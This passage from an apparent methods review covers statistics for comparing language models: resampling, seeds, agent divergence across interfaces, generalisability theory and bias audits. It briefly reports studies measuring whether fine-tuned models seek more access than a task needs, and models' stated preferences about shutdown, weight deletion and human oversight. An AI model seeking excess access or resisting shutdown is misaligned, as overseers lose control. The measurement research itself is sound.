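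Resampling whole requests avoids this mistake. In a *bootstrap*, the tester picks 200 requests at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each request picked, the tester includes all its replies, from both models and every cell. The tester then recalculates the gap, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval.

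Related items also have to stay together. For example, SameFact's safe and unsafe versions of a situation form one unit, as do several questions about the same passage. Miller calculated standard errors on real results, first treating every question as independent and then grouping related questions. On the reading test DROP, which has many questions per passage, grouping by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into several languages, grouping raised it from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

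*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applied these methods to safety behaviour. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it harmful, and tested whether they became more self-interested, for instance by seeking more access than a task required. The test had 30 questions with six paraphrases each. Kaplan paired the replies by paraphrase, and resampled the questions because replies to paraphrases of the same question tend to agree.

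To check the method, Kaplan had every version of the models answer the whole test twice. The true difference between a version's two sets of replies is zero, and the 95% intervals excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' replies and little from the program that classified them, so Wang's finding may extend to some safety tests. Kaplan recommends adding questions. The variance formula suggests that drawing more replies per question would also help, up to a point.

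The smallest change that the same 30 questions could detect was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned before answering, but 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen with reasoning gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, which left little room for variation. The greater precision with reasoning did not remove the need to test without it. After training in which 75% of the advice was harmful, Qwen's score with reasoning was 1.2 points below that of a version trained only on correct advice, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower.

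*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's approach to any number of models by estimating each question's difficulty within a single statistical model. The tester also has to correct for the number of comparisons, since six models form 15 pairs. Hermann and colleagues calculate that even with four models, which form six pairs, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level is about 26%.

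### Why equal seeds do not match the randomness

If two models should be tested on the same items, it seems natural to give them the same random numbers too. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a random number determines which one is chosen. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, so a model given the same prompt and seed can repeat its reply exactly if the software and hardware also behave identically.

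Two models given the same random seed can produce different text because they assign different probabilities to the next token. The same random number might select "No" from one model and "I" from the other, and the next random number then continues two different sentences. After that, the shared seed no longer pairs the outputs in a useful way. Wang writes that fixing the seed "only works on the exact same model". Two wordings of a prompt can also cause this problem within one model.

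Many testers cannot fix the seed. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), most of the providers it used, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, offered no seed setting in their public APIs. Even when a provider accepts a seed, replies may still differ between runs.

Reusing one seed for every question can make the results worse. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B through multiple-choice questions many times, using a single seed for all the questions in a run. Every question in a run received the same random numbers, so some runs favoured a particular answer letter throughout. The variance between runs in how often the model chose each letter was 11.8 times what independent questions would produce. With separate random numbers for each question, the ratio was 1.03. Each draw on each item should have its own seed because the variance formula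 assumes that draws on different items are independent.

A purpose-built method can match the randomness used to sample from different models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) generates text from different models with a common source of randomness, and finds that this can reduce the number of samples needed to compare them. In an ordinary comparison through two companies' APIs, evaluators should treat the models' draws as independent and average over them.

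Seeds are more useful for matching the environment. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reset its simulated environments with the same seed for every method, so all methods started from the same situation. The model provider's replies still varied at a fixed seed. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) used common seeds to control the random incidents and market changes in its simulation.

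### Agents after the first different step

Starting two agents from the same state matches only the beginning of their work. If one opens a file and the other searches the web, they see different things next, and by the tenth step they are responding to different situations.

Two runs of the same agent can also differ. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two scaffolds. With one run per task, an agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers counted. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to different solutions. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, an Opus model and a Qwen model had the same best single-run score, 0.80, but the Qwen model did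 not reproduce that score.

The task is the natural unit for comparing agents. A tester can run each agent several times per task, average the runs, and resample whole tasks. This shows how much the agents' results differ, but not which step or which part of the interface caused the difference.

### One set of actions, two interfaces

*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* addressed both questions by comparing the Model Context Protocol (MCP) with the command line. It tested six models in three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (science experiments).

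The study first defined a shared *action contract*, a list of the actions available in each state and the details that each action requires. The action "click the next button" is a structured tool call in the MCP version and a typed command, with the button's name in quotation marks, in the command-line version. A program translates both into the same action, and the same software checks and carries it out. An agent can take the same actions through either interface.

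Every model attempted 134 tasks in ALFWorld and 100 in each of the other environments through both interfaces, which makes 2,004 pairs of episodes. The table shows the scores in percent.

| Model | ALFWorld: command line / MCP | WebShop: command line / MCP | ScienceWorld: command line / MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 / 41.8 | 58.3 / 64.1 | 41.0 / 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 / 35.1 | 59.5 / 56.8 | 46.9 / 53.0 |
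| Qwen3-14B | 56.7 / 20.1 | 59.5 / 64.4 | 39.5 / 35.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 / 78.4 | 61.6 / 65.7 | 61.3 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 99.3 / 95.5 | 83.0 / 83.5 | 77.5 / 75.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.7 / 67.2 | 84.5 / 83.3 | 51.2 / 54.0 |

With MCP, Qwen3-14B scored 36.6 points lower than with the command line on ALFWorld (20.1 against 56.7) but 4.9 points higher on WebShop (64.4 against 59.5). The ALFWorld difference is far too large to be chance, but the WebShop difference could be, because the unpaired difference between two yes/no scores near 60% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points. Pairing and WebShop's partial credit would probably reduce that error, but the published scores have no confidence intervals. Even if the true difference on WebShop were zero, the effect of the interface would depend heavily on the environment.

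The ALFWorld column also shows how much the interface can change a comparison between models. Qwen3-14B and Gemini tied at 56.7 with the command line, but Gemini led by 47 points with MCP. Qwen3-14B led the smaller Qwen3-4B by 12 points with the command line but trailed it by 22 with MCP, a crossing interaction.

The two episodes in a pair diverged in 94.3% of cases (1,889 of 2,004), usually near the beginning. The study counted only differences in the chosen action, its result, or how it failed and how the agent recovered, and ignored differences in format. It does not report how often two episodes through the *same* interface diverge. The episodes ran at temperature 0, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that runs vary even at that setting, so the interface may not have caused some of these divergences. Running the MCP episodes twice would provide this baseline.

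Divergence also does not always change the outcome. In one ScienceWorld pair, the agents selected different orange seeds and both completed the task. In a WebShop pair, the command-line agent searched for "men's dress shirts", and the apostrophe broke the quotation marks around its search. Its second attempt at the search worked, but it ran out of steps, while the MCP agent completed the task. The apostrophe started the divergence, but a single pair cannot show that it caused the failure many steps later.

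### Matched states and whole episodes

*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* also tested the models in 338 saved states to measure the interface's immediate effect. In each state, it kept the environment and history fixed and independently switched three parts of the interface between MCP and command-line forms: how the available actions were presented, the required reply format, and the feedback on earlier actions. It sampled the models eight times under each of the eight combinations, at a temperature of 0.6.

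For Qwen3-32B on ALFWorld, changing only the reply format from MCP to the command line sharply raised the share of replies that the program could not translate into an action. The share rose from 1% to 87% with the MCP presentation and from 0% to 89% with the command-line presentation. Everything else in the state was the same, so these increases can be attributed to the reply format. Comparing whole episodes cannot support such a conclusion, because all three components change together and the histories soon differ too.

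Once paired runs diverge, even a simple comparison between them can mislead. When an action failed on WebShop, the software accepted Qwen3-4B's next attempt 77% of the time with MCP and 50% with the command line. The two interfaces produced different kinds of failure, and some kinds may be easier to fix, so this gap doesn't establish that MCP makes recovery easier. A fair test of recovery would start both interfaces from the same failed action.

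Matched states do not show how often an agent gets into such states or how much a bad step affects the final outcome. Averaged over the other components, the command-line reply format raised Qwen3-32B's failure rate on ALFWorld by 84.4 points. For the average to be that high, well over half of its replies must have failed even when all three components had their command-line form. In the ordinary command-line episodes, only 5.7% of its attempts failed, and it completed 73.9% of the tasks. The higher temperature or the selection of states may explain the contrast. Either way, a prediction based on the matched states would have greatly underestimated the model's performance.

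The 21,632 replies come from only 338 saved states, with 64 repeated draws from each. These states cover 18 model-environment pairs, or about 19 states per pair. The study therefore resampled whole source tasks and kept all eight combinations together.

Whole episodes show all the effects of the interface, including errors that build up and mistakes the agent later corrects, so they are the right evidence for someone choosing between MCP and the command line for a product. Matched states are better for finding out what to repair.

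The researchers also tested a repair in whole episodes. When an action failed, they had Gemini choose an action again, then held that choice fixed while Gemini rewrote it in the required format. Scores rose by 0.8 to 9.0 points across all six combinations of environment and interface. This supports the idea that format errors were lowering Gemini's scores. But the procedure also gave Gemini an extra request to reconsider its action, and sometimes a reminder about the task or the failure. A control that included the extra request and the reminder without fixing the choice would show how much of the gain came from repairing the format.

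## When to average over interfaces and when to report them separately

A tester who tries four paraphrases of an instruction, each in text and through a tool, gets eight refusal rates for every model, which is more than most readers want. Averaging over the paraphrases loses little, because few people care which of four equivalent wordings the tester used. Averaging over text and tools, however, gives a refusal rate that may describe neither a chatbot nor an agent.

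Statisticians distinguish *random* factors from *fixed* ones. A factor is random, or interchangeable, when its levels represent a larger population, and differences between them are noise. For example, four paraphrases might represent all the wordings that would have worked as well. A factor is fixed when the claim is about those particular levels, as in a comparison of a company's chatbot with its agent, where the differences are results.

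### A rule for each factor

*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) gives a rule for when to average over a factor and when to report its levels separately. If the reported result specifies the factor's level, as "two-shot accuracy" specifies the number of solved examples in the prompt, the factor is fixed and each level needs its own result. If the result does not specify the level, and any level could stand in for any other, the tester should average over the factor. When in doubt, the tester should treat the factor as fixed. The tester must decide before the analysis, because anyone who decides afterwards can hide an awkward disagreement by averaging over it.

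| Factor | Does the result usually name the level? | Can one level stand in for another? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | No | Yes, if the meaning is the same | Average |
| Option order | No | Yes | Average |
| Number of examples | Yes | No, since examples add information | Report each |
| Text or tool call | Not always | No, since a tool call acts on something | Report each |

The first three rows follow Li and Ni's classification, and the last applies their rule to the channel. The last row also shows why the rule needs its second condition, without which a tester could treat any factor as noise by not mentioning it. For example, the claim "The model refuses 65% of harmful requests" doesn't specify a channel, but declining in words and leaving a tool unused are different events.

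Whether a factor is interchangeable or fixed depends on the claim. Wording is interchangeable in a claim about how Llama 3.3 handles an insider-trading scenario, but fixed in a claim about the published version of that scenario, which may have entered training data. Averaging over option order is right for a claim about a model's average answer, but it hides the position locks that Won and colleagues found, so testers should also keep the results for each order.

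Researchers also disagree about which prompting styles are interchangeable. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats plain prompts, prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning and prompts that imitate document retrieval as samples from one population of common strategies. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) would usually keep direct and step-by-step prompting separate, because switching between them can change how a program reads the answers, or even what the test measures.

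The choice of which prompts to average over can greatly change how much of the variance is attributed to wording. Messing ran the benchmark MMLU with four prompts, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. Wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies broke off early. Messing excluded it because it changed the answer format. Including it, with the broken-off replies marked wrong, would have raised the share due to wording to 70%. The exclusion is reasonable, but unless the criterion was recorded beforehand, readers can't be sure that the prompt's low score didn't motivate it.

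### Sixteen reversals and their averages

Li and Ni tested 15 small open models on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, and 11 of those models on three other multiple-choice benchmarks. The models answered every question under 16 combinations of four wordings and four option orders, first without solved examples (zero-shot) and then with two (two-shot). They averaged over the 16 combinations but kept the zero-shot and two-shot results separate. They named a winner only if the same model was clearly ahead in both, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

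Of the 270 pairs of models, 221 had the same clear winner in both settings and 33 were undecided in at least one. The other 16 had opposite winners. On ARC-Easy, for example, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points zero-shot and trailed it by 16.6 points two-shot. The average puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points. When Li and Ni pooled the two settings, they found a single winner for 15 of the 16 reversals. In SameFact, Mistral similarly led DeepSeek by 3 points on average, even though there were gaps of more than 20 points in both directions.

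An average of this kind does have a meaning, but it depends on the mix of settings. If a share w of prompts contains the two examples, then

Qwen's lead = 16.6 × w − 3.8 × (1 − w)

Qwen is ahead whenever w is above 19%. A company that knows how its own prompts are divided between the two settings can put its own value of w into the formula. A tester who pools the two settings assumes that w is 50%, usually without evidence.

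Fifteen of the 16 reversals involve Llama-3.2-3B. Its average accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 88.5% zero-shot to 67.7% two-shot, seemingly because of how the examples were formatted. Li and Ni had put the examples directly before each question. When they presented the same examples as earlier turns of a chat, two-shot accuracy with the options in their original order rose from 67% to 89%. A report of this model's two-shot accuracy should therefore include how the tester supplied the examples.

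Averaging over wording and order worked better. Li and Ni repeatedly picked winners using two of the four wordings and checked them on the other two. The winner changed in 34 of 1,324 checks (2.6%). When they held back option orders instead, it changed in 1 of 1,305 checks. Even so, 5 of the 93 pairs with a clear winner on ARC-Easy reversed under at least one combination of wording and order, so the average does not predict the winner for every prompt.

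Analysing the settings separately makes it harder to detect an overall winner. In simulations where one model was better in both settings, the separate analysis found the winner for 89.5% of pairs and the pooled analysis for nearly all. For models that were almost tied, the figures were 4.5% and 33.3%. But when the simulation contained reversals, the pooled analysis declared a false overall winner for 64.6% of them and the separate analysis never did. This is why Li and Ni advise treating doubtful factors as fixed. With more settings, the separate analysis would miss more winners, because every setting has to give a clear result before the tester can name an overall winner.

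### Generalisability theory

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed *generalisability theory* for tests of people. A researcher using it first states what the study is measuring, then lists the *facets*, which are conditions that could have been different, such as the instrument or the replicate. If an experiment crosses the facets, the researcher can divide the variance of the scores among its sources.

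The generalisability coefficient, the share of the variance that fresh conditions would reproduce, depends on whether the study treats each facet as fixed or interchangeable. Variation from a facet counts as error if the facet is interchangeable, and as part of what the study set out to measure if it is fixed.

Jason Hung's *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, written for a research sprint in August 2026, applies the theory to a field with conflicting results. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) reported that language models have coherent preferences, while Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) found them in only 10.4% of the model-category combinations they tested. The two groups used different models, outcomes and instruments, so nobody could tell which difference caused the disagreement.

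Hung kept the models and outcomes fixed and varied the instrument. The 15 outcomes included shutdown, deletion of the model's weights, human oversight, criticism and free time. Eight models responded to each of them through five instruments, with five replicates:

- a forced choice between two described outcomes;
- a "ramp" with numbers, where one option earns points but also carries a cost of rising intensity, and the score is the level at which the model stops taking the points;
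- a similar ramp that describes the intensity in words;
- a direct question about the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another;
- a request to predict which of two outcomes the model would choose.

These instruments have different units, so Hung rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to a common average and spread. Readers can therefore compare how the models order the outcomes, but they can't conclude that one model is more averse to everything than another, because the rescaling removes such differences.

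The analysis needed a score in every cell, and three models (Claude, Llama and Hermes) had too many gaps. The variances below come from the remaining five:

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering common to all models and instruments | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Differences between instruments, common to all models | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Differences between models, common to all instruments | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
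| Differences between models that depend on the instrument | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Variation between replicates | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

Only the third and fourth rows concern lasting differences between models, and the share of these that depends on the instrument is

0.1963 / (0.0279 + 0.1963) = 87.6%

The 87.6% is a share of the model-specific variance, excluding variation between replicates. It does not mean that the instrument determines 87.6% of every preference score.

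Some of that share could have come from imprecise scoring. Hung therefore simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one set of preferences that drove all five instruments. In these simulations, the share averaged 27.8%, had a 95th percentile of 36.5%, and never reached 45%. In the real data, removing any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that did not fit the verbal ramp well left the share between 77.7% and 93.4%.

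The study still has important weaknesses. One author carried it out in a short sprint, making every call through one gateway in under two hours. Five models are a small sample. The missing answers were not random, since Claude refused 18.4% of the time and gave a trade-off rate of exactly zero on every scored item. Claude was excluded, which matters because Anthropic has promised to ask its models about their preferences before retiring them. Gemini stayed in the analysis although 96% of its trade-off rates were also zero. Rescaling would have magnified the few differences left in its answers, which may have added to the instrument's apparent effect. But the share remained high whichever model or instrument Hung removed, so this one combination cannot explain it.

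### Ten instruments or ten replicates

Three of these variances are enough to calculate the coefficient for a model's ordering of the outcomes:

coefficient = shared / (shared + instrument-dependent / instruments + replicate / (instruments × replicates))

With five instruments and five replicates, this gives

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.0279 / 0.08028 = 0.348

With one of each, it gives 0.0279 / 0.5521 = 0.051. The formula also predicts the coefficient for studies that nobody has run:

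| Instruments | Replicates | Scores per model and outcome | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.348 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.516 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 0.810 |

Doubling the replicates from five to ten raises the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the instruments raises it to 0.516 with the same number of scores. This is because adding instruments reduces the error from both instruments and replicates, while adding replicates reduces only the error from replicates. Even unlimited replicates on five instruments would leave the coefficient at 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5) = 0.415. Ten instruments used once each give the same coefficient as five used five times each, with 10 scores instead of 25. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about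 38 instruments with five replicates each.

These coefficients treat the instruments as interchangeable. Suppose a researcher instead makes a claim about one named instrument and uses it five times. The instrument-dependent variance then belongs to the signal:

(0.0279 + 0.1963) / (0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279/5) = 0.774

The same study has a coefficient of only 0.096 if the claim is meant to hold for other instruments. A researcher could repeat the study and get much the same ordering of outcomes, but this would support only the claim about that instrument, not the conclusion that the preferences belong to the model.

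*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes an extreme version of this mistake, in which a judge model always gives the same grade when the instruction and the answer are the same. Repeating one instruction would give a perfect reliability of 1.000. In simulations that also varied the phrasing of the scoring instruction across three versions, the estimated coefficient averaged 0.865.

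### Which preferences carried over

An average over 15 outcomes can hide large differences between them, so Hung also analysed each outcome separately. Here are five of them, with coefficients for five instruments and five replicates:

| Outcome | Differences between models, common to all instruments | Differences that depend on the instrument | Variation between replicates | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
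| Human oversight | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.223 | 0.894 |
| Criticism | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.240 | 0.769 |
| Properties of a successor model | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.346 | 0.746 |
| Shutdown | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.295 | 0.305 |
| Weight deletion | 0.000 | 0.683 | 0.490 | 0.000 |

Human oversight was the only outcome with a coefficient above 0.80. The models kept roughly the same relative positions on it whichever instrument Hung used. With a single instrument, the coefficient would still have been below 0.80, because even unlimited replicates would only raise it to 0.154 / (0.154 + 0.047) = 0.77.

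The models differed more on weight deletion than on most other outcomes, but its coefficient was zero because the differences changed from one instrument to the next. The zero does not mean that the models are indifferent to deletion. The coefficient was also zero for leaving a distressing conversation, keeping memories between conversations and having less computing power. Anthropic already acts on two of these outcomes, by promising to preserve the weights of retired models and by letting Claude Opus 4 end some conversations, but these instruments cannot establish that one model wants either more than another does.

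The best of 15 results is often partly luck, especially with only five models. A standard F test on the published variances suggests that a coefficient as high as 0.894 would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times if the models did not differ. That result would survive a correction for 15 outcomes, but the results for criticism and successor models would not. The test assumes that the five instruments provide independent evidence, which is doubtful.

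### Whether the instruments measure one thing

Hung averaged the ordering of the outcomes over all eight models and correlated the averages between instruments. Forced choice and self-prediction agreed almost perfectly (0.99), and the numerical and verbal ramps agreed well (0.86). But forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical ramp and at −0.29 with the verbal one. With only 15 outcomes, a correlation of 0.01 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.5. The negative correlation could also result from a mistake in direction, because Hung had to write the favourable half of the verbal ramp.

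The five instruments therefore belong to about three families. If near-duplicate instruments also show similar differences between the models, the coefficient of 0.348 is too high a prediction for new kinds of instrument.

The families may disagree because all five instruments measure the same preference with different distortions, or because they measure different things. In a forced choice, the model picks the better of two outcomes. In a ramp, the model is told to collect as many points as possible, and the test measures how much of an unwanted outcome it will accept to get them. A ramp may therefore partly measure how closely the model follows instructions.

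Economists face the same problem when they ask people what they would pay for something. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) put nine scenarios to language models in two formats. When asked for the highest yearly tax it would accept, Claude Haiku gave median answers from $575 to $1,650. When asked to vote on a fixed tax, it accepted $3,000 in every draw, even though this version described a lower income. These results differ too much for both formats to be accurate measures of the most Haiku would accept. Its answers to the open question were also unstable, and were 2.8 times as high when it could reason before answering.

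If the instruments measure different things, there is no single preference to measure, so the low coefficient doesn't mean that one was measured poorly. Building 38 instruments would then give a precise average of unlike quantities. Researchers should instead treat the instrument as a fixed factor and make claims such as "GPT ranked free time above criticism in forced choices". Hung similarly asks researchers to name the instrument in the claim. They could still average over small variations within a family of instruments, such as ramps with different numbers.

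Under either reading, the 87.6% shows how poorly a result from one of these instruments predicts the result from another. More correlations among questionnaires will not settle which reading is right. Knowing which scores, if any, predict what a model does when its choice has consequences would help. Hung planned a behavioural task of this kind but did not build it during the sprint.

### Error that more items do not remove

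Treating a factor as interchangeable also obliges the tester to include it in the error bars. Messing shows what goes wrong otherwise. Leaving out interactions and repeated draws, the variance of a benchmark score is

item variance / items + wording variance / wordings + judge variance / judges

Most published intervals include at most the first term. Adding items shrinks that term and leaves the other two as they were. Suppose, as an invented example, that a yes/no score has a standard deviation of 50 points between items, and that the average score varies between equally good wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points. The tester uses one wording:

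| Items | Reported standard error | True standard error | How often the "95%" interval contains the average over all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 91% |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 25% |

The interval narrows, but around the average for that one wording. Messing found the same pattern in a simulation based on 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. In the simulation, language models graded the replies in place of people. With one judge and one prompt, coverage fell to 78% at 2,000 comparisons. Intervals that accounted for the choice of judge and prompt kept coverage at or above 95%.

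The largest source of variance differs between tests. On MMLU, which has an answer key, it was differences between questions. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, the choice of judge and its interactions accounted for 73% of the variance, and the wording of the judge's instruction for less than 0.5%. Messing estimates that using three judges and three prompts on AILuminate, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every planned combination would reduce it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost. A small pilot study can show which factors are worth spending more on.

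The size of the error also depends on which judges the tester regards as interchangeable. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had language models score 42 systems from 0 to 5. With one judge, the coefficient cannot rise above a ceiling, however many items the tester adds:

ceiling = variance between systems / (variance between systems + system-by-judge variance)

For items from the benchmark MT-Bench, the ceiling was 0.60 with nine judges, including an outdated model and a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 with only the six current models. A coefficient therefore means little unless it is reported with the population of judges or instruments it refers to. The estimate of 38 preference instruments has the same limitation, because it assumes new ones would resemble the five Hung tried.

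Asking a better question can help more than adding judges. In a smaller experiment, Anand asked which of two replies was better, and the ceiling rose to 0.99. The new question introduced a different interface effect, as systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their reply came first. A tester can balance the order, which is cheaper than recruiting a large panel of judges.

The choice to treat the interface as fixed or interchangeable can decide whether a leaderboard separates its models at all. Messing reanalysed 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, treating the harness as a version of the prompt. The published intervals, which reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbours in the ranking. Messing's intervals overlapped for all 16. Each model's score shifted separately from one harness to another, with a standard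 deviation of about 3.5 points. The gap between two models therefore varies across harnesses with a standard deviation of about 5 points (3.5 × √2), however many tasks the benchmark contains.

Under Li and Ni's rule, however, a harness that the leaderboard names is fixed. The claim that one model beats another in Terminus 2, the harness behind those scores, therefore needs an error bar that allows for the choice of tasks but leaves out the extra 5 points. Those points should be included if the claim is that the model is the better command-line agent. A company building its own harness needs this broader claim, but the narrower one is enough for a company that will run the model in Terminus 2.

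## Controls that test the attribution itself

Even with a factorial design and plenty of replies, testers can attribute a difference to the wrong cause. The cells may contain different items, or the models may refuse more often in one cell than in another. Some statistics show a gap even when nothing differs. A test may also find no difference because it was too weak to detect one. Testers can check for these problems with a few extra cells and some counting. A bias audit from September 2026 included most of these checks, and one of them revealed an error in the audit itself.

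### A bias that changed direction with the question

Researchers often look for bias with a *correspondence audit*, in which they send applications that are identical except for a name suggesting the applicant's race and gender. Audits of language models have found bias in favour of minorities, bias against them, and sometimes both in the same model. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) proposed that the format of the question explains much of this disagreement. Fourteen models judged requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. When they rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, and Asian claimants 0.05 points higher. When they ranked several requests side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions below White ones, equivalent to losing one place in every 15 rankings. The rankings showed no effect for Black claimants.

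The reversal doesn't always occur. In the hiring study *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), résumés with Indian or Malay associations did worse whether models compared them directly or scored them.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 applications without names in each field and combined each with 40 names, which gave 480 versions per field. Each version went to Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These five models rated it from 1 to 5 and made a yes/no decision on it. They also ranked applications in bundles of four, with ties allowed. The bundles came in four kinds, with 150 of each per field:

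| | One application, four times | Four applications of different quality |
|---|---|---|
| Race varies | Transparent audit | Disguised audit |
| Race does not vary | Only a hobby or neighbourhood differs | Placebo, with applicants in arbitrary groups |

Smaller experiments changed the wording, had the models answer through tool calls, asked them what the requests were for, and repeated part of Lukk's study. The total was 40,726 requests.

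### What the 36 comparisons found

The audit had 36 planned comparisons, one for each of four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants) in three fields and three formats. None remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Tool calls had no detectable effect either. The gap in favourable decisions between Black and White applicants was −0.2 percentage points in text and +1.5 with the tool, and both intervals included zero. The tool only recorded a decision, so this result does not extend to agents that carry out decisions.

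A difference that is not significant after correction for multiple tests is not necessarily zero. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than White applicants' in hiring (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points higher in lending (0.016 to 0.074). The lending estimate is about three standard errors from zero, which would be strong evidence in a single planned test. But its p-value is about 0.002, and correcting for 36 tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.05/36, or about 0.0014.

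Other evidence also suggests that a small rating advantage for some minority applicants remains plausible. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), the source of the applications that Vohra and Ravikiran used, reports a separate audit with different names and models. Four of its 34 comparisons remained significant after correction, all in hiring, and in each of them names suggesting white men had the lowest scores, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Vohra and Ravikiran describe the advantage in their own results as below the correction threshold, not as zero.

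The main test was also an odd choice, because it checked whether the difference between Black and White applicants in hiring reversed between rating and ranking, but Lukk had found a ranking penalty for Asian claimants and none for Black ones. For Asian applicants in hiring, the two formats differed by −0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.24, which is too wide to exclude a reversal of the size Lukk reported.

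### Planting a known effect

A tester who finds nothing has to show that the test could have found something. One way is to plant a difference of known size and see whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four in the disguised triage rankings:

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
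| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the sizes of the planted disparities, so the analysis can detect a large one. But it could not distinguish the two smallest from zero, and the disputed effects are about that small.

A planted effect tests only the steps that come after it. A disparity in the rankings cannot show whether the models associated the names with race, which Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure. *CleanScore* (2026) planted its effect much earlier, by training small models on benchmark questions to check a method for detecting such questions in training data. The method clearly detected them in only one of two model families.

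The opposite check uses a case with no effect. Morla and colleagues ran both checks on their software with two simulated models. One subtracted 25 points from the score of every applicant in one group, so the software had to report a disparity. For the other, which ignored names, the software had to report a disparity of exactly zero.

### Equivalence bounds

A planted effect shows what a test can detect, but the tester needs an *equivalence test* to show how large an effect the real data leave possible. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, researchers should decide before seeing the data on the largest effect that would be too small to matter. They can call the effect negligible if its 90% interval lies entirely within that margin of zero.

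Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's effects as margins, 0.090 points for rating and 0.067 positions for ranking. Their first hiring rankings were too imprecise, so they added 600 bundles to the original 150. The combined estimate put Black applicants 0.008 positions ahead, with a standard error of 0.027:

90% interval = 0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027 = −0.036 to 0.052

Both ends of the hiring interval are within 0.067, so the data exclude a penalty of the published size. The lending and triage data could not have excluded it, because even an estimate of zero would have had an interval of ±0.077 in lending, where the standard error is 0.047, and ±0.137 in triage. The ranking penalty is therefore excluded only for hiring, and that interval is for Black applicants, while the published penalty was for Asian claimants. For ratings, the data exclude an advantage as large as Lukk's in all three fields, but only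 narrowly in hiring, where the interval ends at 0.084.

Some tests neither find a difference nor rule one out. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a sycophancy benchmark, reported a confirmed null for the effect of position on Qwen3-4B's free-form replies, because the effect was within the study's preset margin of 4.5 points. On multiple-choice questions, the bound on the effect was 15.2 points, so the study called that result unresolved.

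Choosing the margin after seeing the results does not work, because any result passes if the margin is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derived its margins from its own data and claims only that effects larger than those margins are excluded, not that smaller ones are negligible.

### Ties, hobbies and placebos

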